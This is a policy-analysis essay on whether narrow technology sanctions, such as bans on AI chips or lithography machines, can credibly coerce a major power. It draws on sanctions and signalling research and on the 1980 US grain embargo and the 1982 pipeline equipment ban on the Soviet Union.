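# Narrow technology sanctions against major powers: cost to the sender, credibility and effect

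## Why sanctions on a major power are hard to threaten, and why narrow ones might help

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade or finance that a state, or a coalition of states, places on another country for a political purpose. The state that threatens or imposes them is the sender, and the state whose behaviour the sender wants to change is the target. A broad sanction, such as a general embargo or very high tariffs on all the target's goods, stops most trade or finance with the target. A narrow sanction stops trade only in a few named goods or services.

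A sender may want coercion or denial. In *The Sanctions Paradox*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (1999) defines coercion as disrupting exchange with a target, or threatening to, unless it meets a stated political demand. Denial means withholding a good to make the target less capable, whatever policy it chooses. A ban on missile parts can therefore succeed as denial even if the target's government changes none of its policies. Drezner's slides for a January 2026 lecture, *What We Know and Don’t Know About Economic Sanctions* (2026), compare the two. Financial coercion calls for clear demands and as much pain as the sender can inflict. Denial involves no demands, but the sender has to be able to bear its own losses for a long time, and other supplier countries have to join in. He thinks denial is rarely possible, because targets find substitutes and smuggling is profitable. He makes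 a partial exception for goods with monopoly suppliers, such as high-tech military goods.

### The trouble with threatening a rival

A large economy loses little by cutting off trade with a small one. When the target is a major power, the sender's own firms, workers and treasury lose a great deal (the direct sender cost), and the target is strong enough to retaliate (the retaliation cost). The target can estimate these losses too, and if they look too high, it will conclude that the sender will not follow through. The threat is then not credible, however much damage the sanction would do. Drezner also warns that great powers are the states best able to resist sanctions and that sanctioning them has a risky history. The American embargo on Japan before the Second World War contributed to the attack on Pearl Harbor.

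Cost is only part of the difficulty. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, built a game-theoretic model in which both sides also anticipate future conflicts, and he expanded it in a book a year later. Each state compares a settlement with deadlock, in which the trade stops and the dispute continues. Deadlock hurts both, but a target that concedes loses more than the point in dispute, because the sender also gains leverage and a reputation for getting its way, which it can use next time. How much this matters depends on how many more conflicts the two states expect.

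Between adversaries the expectation pulls in opposite directions. The sender becomes readier to impose sanctions, even expensive ones, because backing off would weaken its hand in later disputes. The target becomes less ready to concede, for just the same reason. Between allies things run the other way. A sender that expects little conflict threatens only when its own cost is small and the target's is large, but once it does threaten, the target thinks mainly about the immediate loss and tends to give way. Drezner summarises the predictions in four cells:

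| | Little future conflict expected | Frequent future conflict expected |
|---|---|---|
| Target would lose far more than sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Target would lose only slightly more | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

Drezner opens with two cases from the early 1990s. United Nations sanctions after the invasion of Kuwait cost Iraq roughly half its pre-war national product, but Iraq gave up no Kuwaiti territory until an army forced it out. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, an ally, over housing construction in the occupied territories. The Israeli government lost the next election, and its successor agreed to freeze new settlements. These cases differ in too many ways to prove much, especially in the size of the demand. A comparison later in the book controls for more. Washington pressed South Korea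 in the 1970s and North Korea in the 1990s to give up nuclear weapons programmes, and Drezner judges that refusal would have cost them about the same. South Korea yielded to the threat, while North Korea, which expected many more disputes with the United States, yielded only when Washington offered inducements.

In the model, a costly threat against a rival major power may be more believable than the costs alone suggest, because senders accept losses to avoid looking weak before an adversary. However, the target's stubbornness makes the threat less effective. A sanction that costs the sender less does not directly reduce that stubbornness, but it can widen the gap between the two sides' losses, which moves the dispute from the bottom row of the table to the top. Because the two sides are still rivals, the best outcome available is moderate concessions.

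### The case for narrow measures

The argument for narrow measures rests on three premises:

1. A narrow measure costs the sender little, so the target believes the threat.
2. If the measure falls on a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers make and that buyers cannot soon replace, it hurts the target badly even though little trade stops.
3. Enough hurt makes the target change its policy.

Narrow sanctions can fail in three independent ways. Low cost makes it easy for the sender to act, but some scholars hold that a threat is convincing precisely because it is expensive to make. A chokepoint lasts only until the target finds other suppliers, produces the technology itself or adopts a different method. The target government may also suffer a great deal and still prefer to keep its policy.

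Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sender expects to gain 10 by carrying out its threat after a refusal, for instance because other states will take its next threat seriously. The violation it wants the target to stop is worth 20 to the target. The sender will carry out the threat if doing so costs it less than 10. The target will concede if it expects the sender to act and to inflict more than 20 in harm.

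| Measure | Cost to sender | Sender's net result from acting | Harm to target | Target's net result from refusing, if the sender acts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 15 | −5 | 40 | −20 | Not credible; target refuses |
| Narrow, on a replaceable good | 2 | +8 | 12 | +8 | Credible but too weak; target refuses |
| Narrow, on a chokepoint | 2 | +8 | 25 | −5 | Credible and painful; target concedes |
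| Chokepoint, with retaliation of 9 | 11 | −1 | 25 | −5 | Not credible; target refuses |

The broad measure would do the most damage, but threatening it achieves nothing because the sender would lose by using it. Threatening the less damaging chokepoint measure works until the target threatens to retaliate. The sender's cost then rises from 2 to 11, and its threat is no longer credible, even though the cut-off would hurt the target exactly as much as before. This is the main objection to narrow measures: the direct cost may be tiny, but the target chooses the size of the retaliation, which need not be as narrow as the original measure. In the example, any retaliation that costs the sender more than 8 is enough to defeat the threat. Retaliation usually hurts the target too, so its own threat must also be credible.

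The threat of a chokepoint measure has to be more credible than the threat of a broad one, because the target would lose less if the sender acted. Suppose the target would lose 20 by conceding. If the broad measure would inflict a loss of 40, the target should concede once it thinks the sender is more than 50 per cent likely to act. If the chokepoint measure would inflict a loss of 25, that likelihood has to be above 80 per cent.

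The same arithmetic can include Drezner's expectations of future conflict. Suppose the two states are rivals, so that the target would lose another 6 in standing by conceding, and standing firm is worth another 2 to the sender. The sender now gains 12 and loses 11 by acting, so it goes ahead despite the retaliation. The target loses 26 if it concedes and 25 if it does not, so it holds out. Both states suffer losses and the target does not concede, which is roughly the pattern Drezner expects between adversaries.

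The sender's gain of 10 also has to depend on the target's refusal. If the gain comes from weakening the target, the sender has as much reason to cut off the good after a concession as before it, so the target gains nothing by conceding. This is a problem for a sender that wants to use the same ban for both coercion and denial, because the better the ban works as denial, the less the target can trust a promise to lift it.

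### Candidate chokepoints in AI

Four inputs to artificial intelligence come up most often as possible chokepoints. AI chips perform the huge numbers of parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, with AMD and Google among its competitors, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, while Nikon and Canon in Japan also make older types. Chip-design software lets engineers lay out and check billions of transistors before manufacturing. It comes mostly from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and from Siemens EDA, a German-owned business with American roots. Cloud computing means renting computing power in someone else's data centre.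 *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (CRN, 2026) reported figures from the market-research firm Synergy Research Group that gave Amazon, Microsoft and Google together 67 per cent of business spending on cloud infrastructure. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reported that this spending had reached $168 billion worldwide by the third quarter, with Amazon still in the lead.

A supplier with a high market share is a chokepoint only if its customers cannot easily go elsewhere. A customer who loses a cloud account can rent from another provider, or buy servers if it can get the chips, but a chipmaker that needs an extreme-ultraviolet machine has only one possible supplier. However, a cloud provider can end a service already in use, while an installed machine keeps working as long as its owner can maintain it.

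### Does pain change policy?

There is decent statistical evidence that targets concede more when they expect larger losses. Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, used news coverage to estimate how much the target of each recorded sanctions threat stood to lose. Threats succeeded more often when the estimated loss was larger. They also found that threats did better relative to sanctions in force when sender and target had close diplomatic ties, which is less encouraging for a sender whose target is a rival.

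Success rates for sanctions are hard to interpret. One well-known database put the rate at 34 per cent, but the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the same cases and got about 5 per cent. Such counts also have a selection problem. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, points out that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede when threatened, before any are imposed. Most successes should therefore be threats that were never carried out, and a list of imposed sanctions will overrepresent failures. His data supported this for disputes over economic and regulatory goals. It is much less clear whether it holds when a major power's security policy is at stake.

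Iran offers the most useful comparison, because it faced much the same financial sanctions twice. Such sanctions exploit something close to a chokepoint, the central place of the dollar and American capital markets. *How not to sanction* (Drezner 2022) describes how Iran's oil revenue fell by half between 2010 and 2012, and credits the pressure with helping to bring about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran's oil exports dropped from over two million barrels a day in 2017 to under 300,000 by mid-2020, but this time Iran expanded its nuclear work, and estimates of how long it would need to build a bomb fell from a year to a few weeks. The second campaign came with twelve demands, eight of them unrelated to the nuclear programme, and lacked the allied support of the first. Drezner concludes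 that a high cost to the target may be necessary for success but is far from sufficient, and that the sender must also ask for something clear and feasible.

Governments have narrowed sanctions before, for other reasons. After the embargo on Iraq, which many people blamed for a humanitarian disaster, the United Nations and the United States turned to "smart" or targeted sanctions: asset freezes, travel bans, arms embargoes and limits on luxury goods. These were meant to hurt the ruling elite and spare everyone else. Drezner (2011), in *Sanctions Sometimes Smart*, found that they had eased many of the political problems. They drew less criticism from humanitarian groups, divided the Security Council less, and affected so little trade that a sender could maintain them indefinitely at minimal cost. But he found no systematic evidence that they got better results from the target, and he judged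 them worse than broad sanctions in many ways. By one count, arms embargoes changed the target's behaviour less than 8 per cent of the time, yet the governments that imposed them grew more satisfied with them over the years.

Low cost made smart sanctions easy to adopt and easy to leave in place, but concessions did not follow, which should worry anyone who recommends a sanction because it costs the sender little. Still, the review is not a direct test of chokepoint measures. Smart sanctions limit who is hit, while a ban on chips or lithography machines limits what is blocked but still hits a whole industry. Several of the failures in the review also seem to have occurred because the targets found substitutes. When the United States tried to use access to its capital markets against Sudan, Russia and China, they found other financing at little cost. Advocates of chokepoint measures can fairly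 reply that they propose to withhold things that have no such replacement. The Iranian record is harder for them to answer, because the sanctions there caused real pain both times.

### Four questions for each case

Cases can show which premise holds and which gives way, provided one asks the same things of each.

1. **What did the sender cut off, and how large was the trade?** A measure that officials call narrow may cover a large market, and a trivial value of trade may include a part that a whole industry needs.
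2. **What did it cost the sender?** Lost sales belong here along with the price of retaliation, which often arrives later and falls on different firms.
3. **Did the sender state a threat, did the target believe it, and did the sender carry it out?** A ban that arrives without a prior demand tells us little about whether threats work, and a threat that succeeds may leave no ban behind to study.
4. **What did the target suffer, and did it change its policy?** Lost output or slower technical progress may count as denial. Only a change of policy that the target would not otherwise have made counts as coercion.

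## Whether a cheap threat is believed

Advocates of narrow measures assume that a target will believe a threat the sender can cheaply carry out. Critics mainly object that the target learns little when the sender imposes the measure, though they accept that the sender may well do so. A government that cares deeply about a dispute would impose a cheap ban, but so would one that only wants to look busy. The target cannot tell which it is facing, and the difference matters if the dispute gets worse.

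Political scientists call a sender's willingness to bear costs its resolve. The sender knows its own resolve but the target has to guess it, and an irresolute sender has reason to exaggerate it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the target thinks the sender is 40 per cent likely to be resolute, and that a resolute sender would impose the measure 95 per cent of the time. If the measure is so cheap that an irresolute sender would impose it 90 per cent of the time, seeing it imposed should raise the target's estimate to only 41 per cent. If the measure is expensive enough that an irresolute sender would impose it just 20 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to 76 per cent.

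Cheap threats are probably least credible between rivals. Robert Trager notes in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* that in highly adversarial settings, threats with no direct cost sometimes cannot change the other side's beliefs at all. But he does not think talk is always worthless. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, he discusses a private, noncommittal German message to Russia that cost Germany nothing and did not put its reputation at home at risk. The usual theories of costly signals struggle to explain that message.

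### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for a leader to show resolve. The first is sinking costs, which means taking on an expense up front that cannot be recovered, such as that of mobilising troops. The second is tying hands, which means arranging to face a penalty only for failing to follow through. The penalty is usually anger or ridicule from voters and political rivals at home, which political scientists call audience costs.

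The American grain embargo on the Soviet Union in 1980 came close to sinking costs. *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?* (Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz, 2005) cites an estimate that it cost the United States $2.3 billion in exports and the Soviet Union only $225 million in higher prices. That is a very poor ratio for a sanction, but it shows that the sender was willing to bear the loss. An example of tying hands is the 1994 American law that required the president to sanction any state that tested a nuclear device without having a recognised nuclear arsenal. Passing the law cost almost nothing, but a president who ignored it after a test would have been breaking the law.

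In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admits that the absence of bluffing is a puzzle, since real leaders sometimes do bluff.

Narrow sanctions are designed to cost the sender very little, so a sender that wants to show resolve has to add something to them.

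### Chamberlain and Sechser on cheap force

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's book *Cheap Threats* (2016) uses the objection to explain why American military threats so often fail to coerce much weaker states. Starting late in the Cold War, the United States made force easier to use by relying on volunteers and contractors, precision airpower and drones, allied help, and borrowing in place of war taxes. She argues that this made American threats uninformative, because a country that can bomb with little sacrifice may do so over matters it does not care much about. In a standard dataset of international crises, she found that American threats meant to change another state's behaviour succeeded 55 per cent of the time during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards.

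Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, reviews the book and doubts the evidence. The comparison rests on 19 cases, eleven from the Cold War and eight from later. If there were no real difference between the periods, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in five (p = 0.198). He also disputes three of the Cold War successes:

- In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, supposedly threatened China with nuclear attack to end the Korean War. No evidence shows that the threat reached Beijing, and China conceded nothing it had not already agreed to.
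- In 1970 the United States sent ships to the Mediterranean during Syria's invasion of Jordan. Their purpose was to keep the Soviet Union out, and it was breakdowns and Jordanian resistance that stopped the Syrian tanks.
- In 1972 the United States bombed Hanoi and Haiphong to get a ceasefire. North Vietnam signed terms almost identical to ones it had accepted three months earlier, and Washington had to carry out the threat to get even that.

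Counting these three cases as failures lowers the Cold War success rate to 27 per cent and nearly eliminates the difference. Sechser concedes that the cases are ambiguous. Because the result depends so much on how they are coded, the dataset is not enough to settle the question for either side.

Sechser also questions the argument's logic. If force is so cheap for the United States, targets should not doubt that it will use it. Chamberlain answers that targets such as Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi expected some bombing but doubted that the Americans would stay. Sechser replies that they doubted this because force was not cheap enough, since the long ground wars that would have beaten them were still costly. President Obama confirmed Qaddafi's doubt in 2011 by publicly ruling out ground troops in Libya.

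Both scholars write about military threats, mostly against weak states, and neither tests export controls. Still, Sechser argues that a government that goes to great lengths to avoid costs shows that it is sensitive to them, and this point applies well to export controls. A sender that picks a chip ban because the ban spares most of its exporters may be showing the target that it will not impose a general embargo, and that hurting those exporters would be a good way to retaliate.

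### Believing in the ban, and believing it will last

Much of this disagreement goes away once we separate two beliefs a target might hold. One is that the sender will impose this particular measure. The other is that the sender will keep it in place when retaliation starts to hurt, or escalate if it is not enough. Qaddafi did expect air strikes, and low cost is a good reason to expect the sender to impose a measure, but it is a poor reason to expect the sender to persist or escalate.

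Low cost can also help make a threat credible, because a cheap measure is easy to keep up. Sechser cites Amy Zegart's argument that drones make American threats more credible for this reason, and Drezner's finding that senders can maintain targeted sanctions almost indefinitely is consistent with it. But this advantage lasts only until the target retaliates. A sender may also lift a ban because its own firms want the sales back, as has happened with some American chips for China.

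The invented chokepoint example from the previous section shows how much the second belief can matter. Conceding would cost the target 20 and a lasting ban would cost it 25. Suppose a ban lifted after a few months would cost it only 5. Even if the target is certain that the sender will impose the ban, it should concede only if it thinks the ban is more than 75 per cent likely to last.

At most of the AI chokepoints, the sender has to keep a cut-off in place for it to do much damage, because a company that can't get new chips or lithography machines falls behind only gradually.

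Hovi and his colleagues, writing about sanctions in general, give three reasons why a threat might fail: the target thinks it is empty, thinks the sanction will hurt less than conceding, or expects the sanction whatever it does. After a threat fails, imposing the sanction can work only if the target has misjudged something and then learns of its mistake. Their example is Britain's sanctions on the Soviet Union in 1933, after Moscow put British citizens on trial despite a threat from London. In their reading, the Soviet government had doubted that Britain would act, and the sanctions proved it wrong. They expect such cases to be rare. A cheap ban can correct the belief that the sender will do nothing, but on its first day it can do little to correct the belief that the sender will soon give up.

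### What targets seem to learn from sanctions

A 2015 statistical study tests the objection by building a signalling game into its model of 183 sanctions cases in which the sender was a member of the UN Security Council or the G8. The researchers could not observe what target governments believed, so they estimated which payoffs and beliefs would best explain who imposed sanctions, who gave in and who escalated. They then checked whether the target's estimated belief that the sender would escalate changed once sanctions began.

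Before sanctions, targets put the chance of escalation at about 41 per cent on average. Sanctions barely changed that estimate, though it had plenty of room to rise. Military challenges changed comparable estimates much more. The researchers conclude that sanctions are too cheap to distinguish resolute senders from bluffers. This result assumes that governments were playing something like the game in the model, which leaves out the threat stage. It is therefore evidence about whether targets expect escalation, and does not show that they doubt sanctions will be imposed.

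Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, found that the probability of military force rises significantly after a sanction, and that democracies were especially likely to end up in a militarised dispute. If sanctions convinced targets that the sender was serious, targets should back down and senders should seldom need force. They argue that democratic leaders commit themselves in public, while voters and firms press them to design sanctions that cost their own side nothing. The leader then has trouble retreating, and the target has little reason to think the sender is serious.

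This explanation is plausible, but the same pattern fits several others. Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, also finds that sanctions have tended to precede military force since the end of the Cold War. He argues that states that care a lot about an issue are more likely both to impose sanctions and to fight later. If so, sanctions are a sign of resolve, and the targets that ignored them made a mistake. *Sanctioning violence*, an analysis of pairs of states from 1914 to 2000, found that sanctioned countries were also more likely to face military action from states that had no part in the sanctions, which a failed signal from the sender would not explain. Zeng, in *Tools of the Weak?*, argues that sanctions mainly communicate hostility. He finds that they raise the risk of escalation only where both countries already see each other as a serious threat, and that the effect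 grows with the economic cost. Major-power rivals meet that condition, so making a sanction more expensive in order to look serious could make escalation between them more likely.

Experiments avoid the problem that serious disputes produce both sanctions and wars. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) first adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair. Instalment costs fall due later, whatever the target does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are ones the sender pays now but can offset by carrying out the threat. Bomb shelters, for example, cost money to build but make a war less damaging if one comes. Sales lost under an export ban look most like instalment costs, because they mount up for as long as the ban lasts and the sender can stop them by lifting it.

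Quek then recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. Each read about a Country X that threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. The threat came with one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

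| Kind of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk and tied-hands costs, a high-cost signal was more convincing than a costless one, but a low-cost signal was not. For instalment costs, a high-cost signal was more convincing than a low-cost one (p = 0.040) but not clearly more convincing than a costless one (p = 0.147). Low costs made a signal more convincing only when they were reducible.

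This counts against the idea that modest export losses will prove a sender's resolve, but we should not rely on it too heavily. The participants were members of the public judging a war threat between imaginary countries, and no one asked them whether X would keep fighting once it became costly. The experiments also suggest that costless threats have some force. In Quek's earlier signalling games, which used real incentives, a costless threat deterred 51 per cent of recipients online and 56 per cent in a laboratory. Adding a small sunk cost made no difference.

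Walentek and colleagues used data closer to real sanctions policy, covering 1,412 sanctions threatened or imposed between 1945 and 2005. They mainly found that threats work better when the target has more to lose, and the effect was large. The dataset, compiled by other researchers, rates the target's expected loss as minor, major or severe. Among 280 threats that the sender never carried out, each step up this scale multiplied the odds of success by nearly six. Whether the sender was a democracy, their proxy for audience costs, did not predict success among these threats, but each step up a three-point scale of the sender's commitment to past sanctions roughly doubled the odds.

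The dataset rates the sender's expected cost from 1 for minor to 3 for severe. The average over 875 cases was 1.06, so at least 94 per cent of these sanctions were expected to cost the sender little. About 40 per cent of all the episodes in the data ended in a concession or a negotiated settlement, so a threat can succeed even when its cost to the sender is low. But the data include too few expensive threats to show whether those would do better. About half of the cases are also trade disputes, where the target may not care much about what the sender will do next.

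### Making a cheap measure informative

The simplest way to make a threat more credible is to commit to it publicly. The sender states its demand and names the measure it will impose if the target refuses, so that doing nothing would be embarrassing. But this commits the leader only to what was announced, so a president can impose a promised ban and drop it six months later. It is also unclear whether voters would punish a retreat, since they might resent higher prices more. *US Public and Economic Coercion* (2026), the plan for an experiment on this question, notes that we know little about how much Americans are willing to pay for economic coercion.

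A record of following through should help too, given what Walentek and colleagues found. Whether other countries are watching is less certain. Venteicher tested whether American sanctions on one country changed how similar countries dealt with the United States, and found no evidence that they did, though he acknowledges that his measures may have been too crude to detect an effect. If there is no such effect, a sender gains less from carrying out a threat than it may suppose, which makes the threat itself less credible.

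A law commits a government to sanctions more firmly than a speech does, but the 1994 nuclear-testing law still failed to deter India and Pakistan. Both tested nuclear devices in May 1998, though the law left little doubt that sanctions would follow, and President Clinton imposed them as required. By July Congress had exempted farm credits, with wheat sales to Pakistan at stake, and in October it let the president waive much of the rest for a year. Walentek and colleagues point out that targets can anticipate this. If governments tend to soften sanctions to please their own businesses, a target has reason to hold out and see whether that happens.

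A sender can make its threat more credible with an automatic trigger. The economist Thomas Schelling advised a state making a threat to "leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying it out. An export rule could do this by making licences lapse after a specified violation unless the government renews them. Some proposals for AI agreements also include automatic penalties. However, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) argues from Cold War crises that states avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. Governments might accept a trigger for a cheap export ban more readily than one for a war, but only if they trust the test for a violation. The rule also needs a way to end the ban once the target complies, or the target gains nothing by complying.

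The most promising addition may be to prepare for retaliation, which is a reducible cost in Quek's sense. A sender could stockpile goods the target is likely to withhold, pay for alternative suppliers, or set aside money to compensate its exporters. These measures cost money now but make the ban cheaper to sustain later, so they affect whether the sender will persist as well as whether it will act. No one has tested reducible costs on sanctions, and Quek's experiment used the most favorable case, in which the sender could recover the whole cost. New mines and factories also take years to build, and a target that sees the sender preparing can use that time to stockpile chips and develop substitutes.

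## The Soviet Union, 1980–1982: a grain embargo and a ban on pipeline equipment

In January 1980 the United States cut off most of its grain sales to the Soviet Union and promised to shield its own farmers from the loss. It lifted the embargo less than sixteen months later. By the end of 1981 it had imposed a smaller measure, a ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, which it lifted within a year. Both measures were narrow in the sense that each covered only a few goods, but the farm contracts that the embargo stopped were worth about $2.4 billion, roughly ten times the two largest American sales that the pipeline ban is known to have blocked. This section applies the first section's four questions to both measures to show where the cost fell when Washington restricted a much smaller trade.

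### Seventeen million tons of grain

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979. On 4 January President Jimmy Carter suspended farm exports to the Soviet Union, apart from the 8 million tons of wheat and corn a year that an earlier agreement obliged the United States to allow. The Soviet Union was unusually exposed because its harvest had been disastrous, and in October Washington had given it permission to buy up to 25 million tons of grain. The CIA's *USSR* (1981) put the grain withheld at 17 million tons. Soybeans and soybean products bring the total to about 18 million. The embargo targeted Soviet livestock, which needed imported feed.

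Carter imposed the embargo within days of the invasion, without threatening it first, so the case is weak evidence of whether Moscow would have believed a threat. The General Accounting Office's *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting The Impact Of The Soviet Grain* (1981), an audit for Congress, reports that officials meant the embargo as a message that aggression and normal trade did not go together. Later, by early 1981, Western governments were warning of new grain sanctions over Poland, and the CIA thought the warnings might make Moscow more careful with its grain reserves. The Soviet army never invaded Poland, but Moscow had many other reasons to hold back.

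American farms had supplied 62 per cent of Soviet grain imports over the previous eight years, which looks like a chokepoint. It was not one, because other countries grow the same crops. When American officials met the other big exporters on 12 January, none agreed to cut its sales. Australia, Canada and the European Community did promise not to replace the missing American grain, but they would commit only to "traditional or historic levels", which in practice meant about as much as they had ever sold. Argentina refused to cooperate at all. The CIA's estimates of Soviet grain imports for the year to September 1980, in millions of tons, were:

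| Supplier | Expected without the embargo | Estimated actual |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.9 | 8.4 |
| Argentina | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Australia | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Canada | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| All others | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Total | 36.0 | 27.6 |

The Soviet Union therefore replaced about half of the grain it had lost. The United States also annoyed Canada and Australia, which were supposed to be helping with the embargo, by signing a grain agreement with China. Both countries saw this as intruding on one of their traditional markets.

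Some of the remaining shortage came from congestion at the docks. Shipping grain from Argentina's shallow ports took about twice as many ships as shipping the same amount from American ports, and the extra arrivals clogged Soviet harbours. Moscow drew down its stocks, which held the fall in animal feed to 2 per cent. Meat production fell 3 per cent in 1980, although the CIA had expected no fall. The agency forecast imports of 34 million tons for the following year, as much as Soviet ports could handle, whether or not the embargo continued. Zeimetz's *Effects on the USSR of the 1980 U.S. Embargo on Agricultural Exports*, a study for the Department of Agriculture, also found little short-term effect on Soviet livestock.

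### The bill at home

The Department of Agriculture had no plan ready to compensate exporters and farmers. It bought 202 export contracts for about $2.4 billion and resold them, mostly to the same companies, for about $2.1 billion. Including payments to delay deliveries, its provisional loss was $475 million. It spent another $978 million on 8.3 million tons of grain from farmers and country elevators, at prices well above the market, and expected to spend $141 million on storing and moving it. The total was about $1.6 billion, but the government could still sell the grain, so its final loss on these measures was probably well below that. *U.S. Embargoes on Agricultural Exports* (Lipovsky, Grant and colleagues, 1983), a report for the US International Trade Commission, treats the $475 million as a minimum and has no estimate for the cost of higher price supports.

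Sources disagree about whether farm prices fell. GAO assumed they had. The trade commission's staff ran 14 regressions, and none showed a statistically significant effect of the embargo on prices or total exports. One commissioner, Paula Stern, suggested that government purchases and new customers had softened the embargo's effect. Her three colleagues answered that the model left an average of 46 per cent of the variation unexplained, so it could not show that the embargo had no effect. They were right, but their objection does not show that prices fell much.

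The $2.3 billion estimate of lost exports quoted in the previous section probably overstates the American loss, because exporters found other buyers. American wheat exports were 24 per cent higher in 1982/83 than in 1978/79. But the American share of the world wheat market fell by four percentage points over the same period, while Argentina's share of the wheat and coarse grain market rose from 6 to 10 per cent. Exporters told the commission that customers now saw the United States as unreliable. farmdoc daily (2018), a University of Illinois publication, argues that the damage more likely came from the combined effect of four restrictions on farm exports between 1973 and 1980.

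President Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo on 24 April 1981. He said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1981) that he was keeping a campaign promise and that farmers had been "unfairly singled out" by an "ineffective national policy". Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan and stayed until 1989. Gutman reported in *Reagan's grain decision still mystifies* that Reagan had overruled his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, and that NATO's secretary-general thought the decision had weakened the American position.

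Congress then made it harder to threaten another such embargo. A 1981 law requires the government to support farmers' incomes if a president restricts farm exports to a country for foreign-policy reasons but not other exports. A second law, in force from January 1983, protects existing farm contracts due for delivery within 270 days. A later president could still stop grain sales, but it would take longer and cost the government more.

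### A ban built around one part

The pipeline was to run 4,650 kilometres from the Urengoy gas field in Siberia to the Soviet Union's western border and supply Western Europe. American officials argued that it would make allies dependent on Soviet gas and earn Moscow billions of dollars a year, and Reagan raised the matter with West Germany's chancellor as early as April 1981. On 13 December 1981 the Polish government declared martial law and moved to crush the independent trade union Solidarity. Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible, and at the end of the month he stopped licensing exports of American oil and gas equipment to the country.

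Gas loses pressure as it travels, so the pipeline needed 41 compressor stations. The compressors run on turbines, which burn some of the gas to spin a bladed shaft called a rotor. Firms in Britain, Italy and West Germany were to build 120 turbines to a design by the American company General Electric, which would supply the rotors. *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a briefing for Congress (Hardt and Gold, 1982), records that the US government refused General Electric a licence for $175 million of rotors and other components. The ban also blocked Caterpillar's $80 million sale of 200 pipelaying machines, but the Japanese firm Komatsu sold the Soviet Union similar ones.

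Rotors were harder to replace. Jonathan Stern, a London specialist in Soviet energy, said in a March 1982 newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand that General Electric was the only company able to make them in large numbers, though they were not especially advanced. One French firm, Alsthom-Atlantique, had a licence to make some, and a month before martial law it had taken a Soviet order for 40 sets. About 20 of General Electric's own sets had already reached Europe. Together these would equip half the turbines, which could move well over half the gas because cutting compressor power reduces the flow by a much smaller proportion.

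Reagan tried to close this gap on 18 June 1982 by extending the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that produced under American licences. This was extraterritorial control, an export rule that binds foreign firms because their products contain or derive from the sender's technology. Its legal basis was that General Electric's licensees had agreed to follow American regulations when they resold the technology or its products (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Alsthom replied that its licence restricted sales of the technology, not of finished rotors, and that Washington could not change the rules for contracts already signed. The European Community's foreign ministers said the extension broke international law.

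Washington had warnings before it extended the sanctions to subsidiaries and licensees. In February the State Department opposed such a step, partly because it was still asking the allies for similar measures, according to an options paper in the CIA's files, *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982). Another CIA paper, *Comments on Scope of Sanctions Involving Oil and Gas Equipment Exports*, reported that the French government had said it would not undercut the American sanctions and that Alsthom had no plans to expand its capacity. It also predicted that most European governments would react strongly to a wider ban. French restraint may not have lasted, and West Germany had already said that its own promise did not cover existing contracts. Even so, Washington probably lost some existing cooperation by extending the sanctions.

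### Allied firms and their governments

The two general contracts for the compressor stations, with a Franco-German group and with Italy's Nuovo Pignone, were worth $1.5 billion. That is about six times the American sales just described. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) set out what the main firms had at stake and how their governments had responded by early August:

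| Country | Firm and stake | Government's response |
|---|---|---|
| France | Alsthom: 40 rotor sets, $60 million | Ordered French firms to honour their contracts |
| Britain | John Brown: a loss of about $250 million if it failed to deliver | Ordered John Brown and three American-owned firms to deliver |
| West Germany | AEG-Kanis: $250 million of turbines, nearly two years' sales | Had no power to order delivery, but encouraged it |
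| Italy | Nuovo Pignone: $560 million for 19 compressor stations | Said contracts would be honoured, but gave no order |

Some newspapers reported later that month that the West German and Italian governments had also given orders (for example, *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*, in Papers Past). Either way, firms in all four countries defied the ban.

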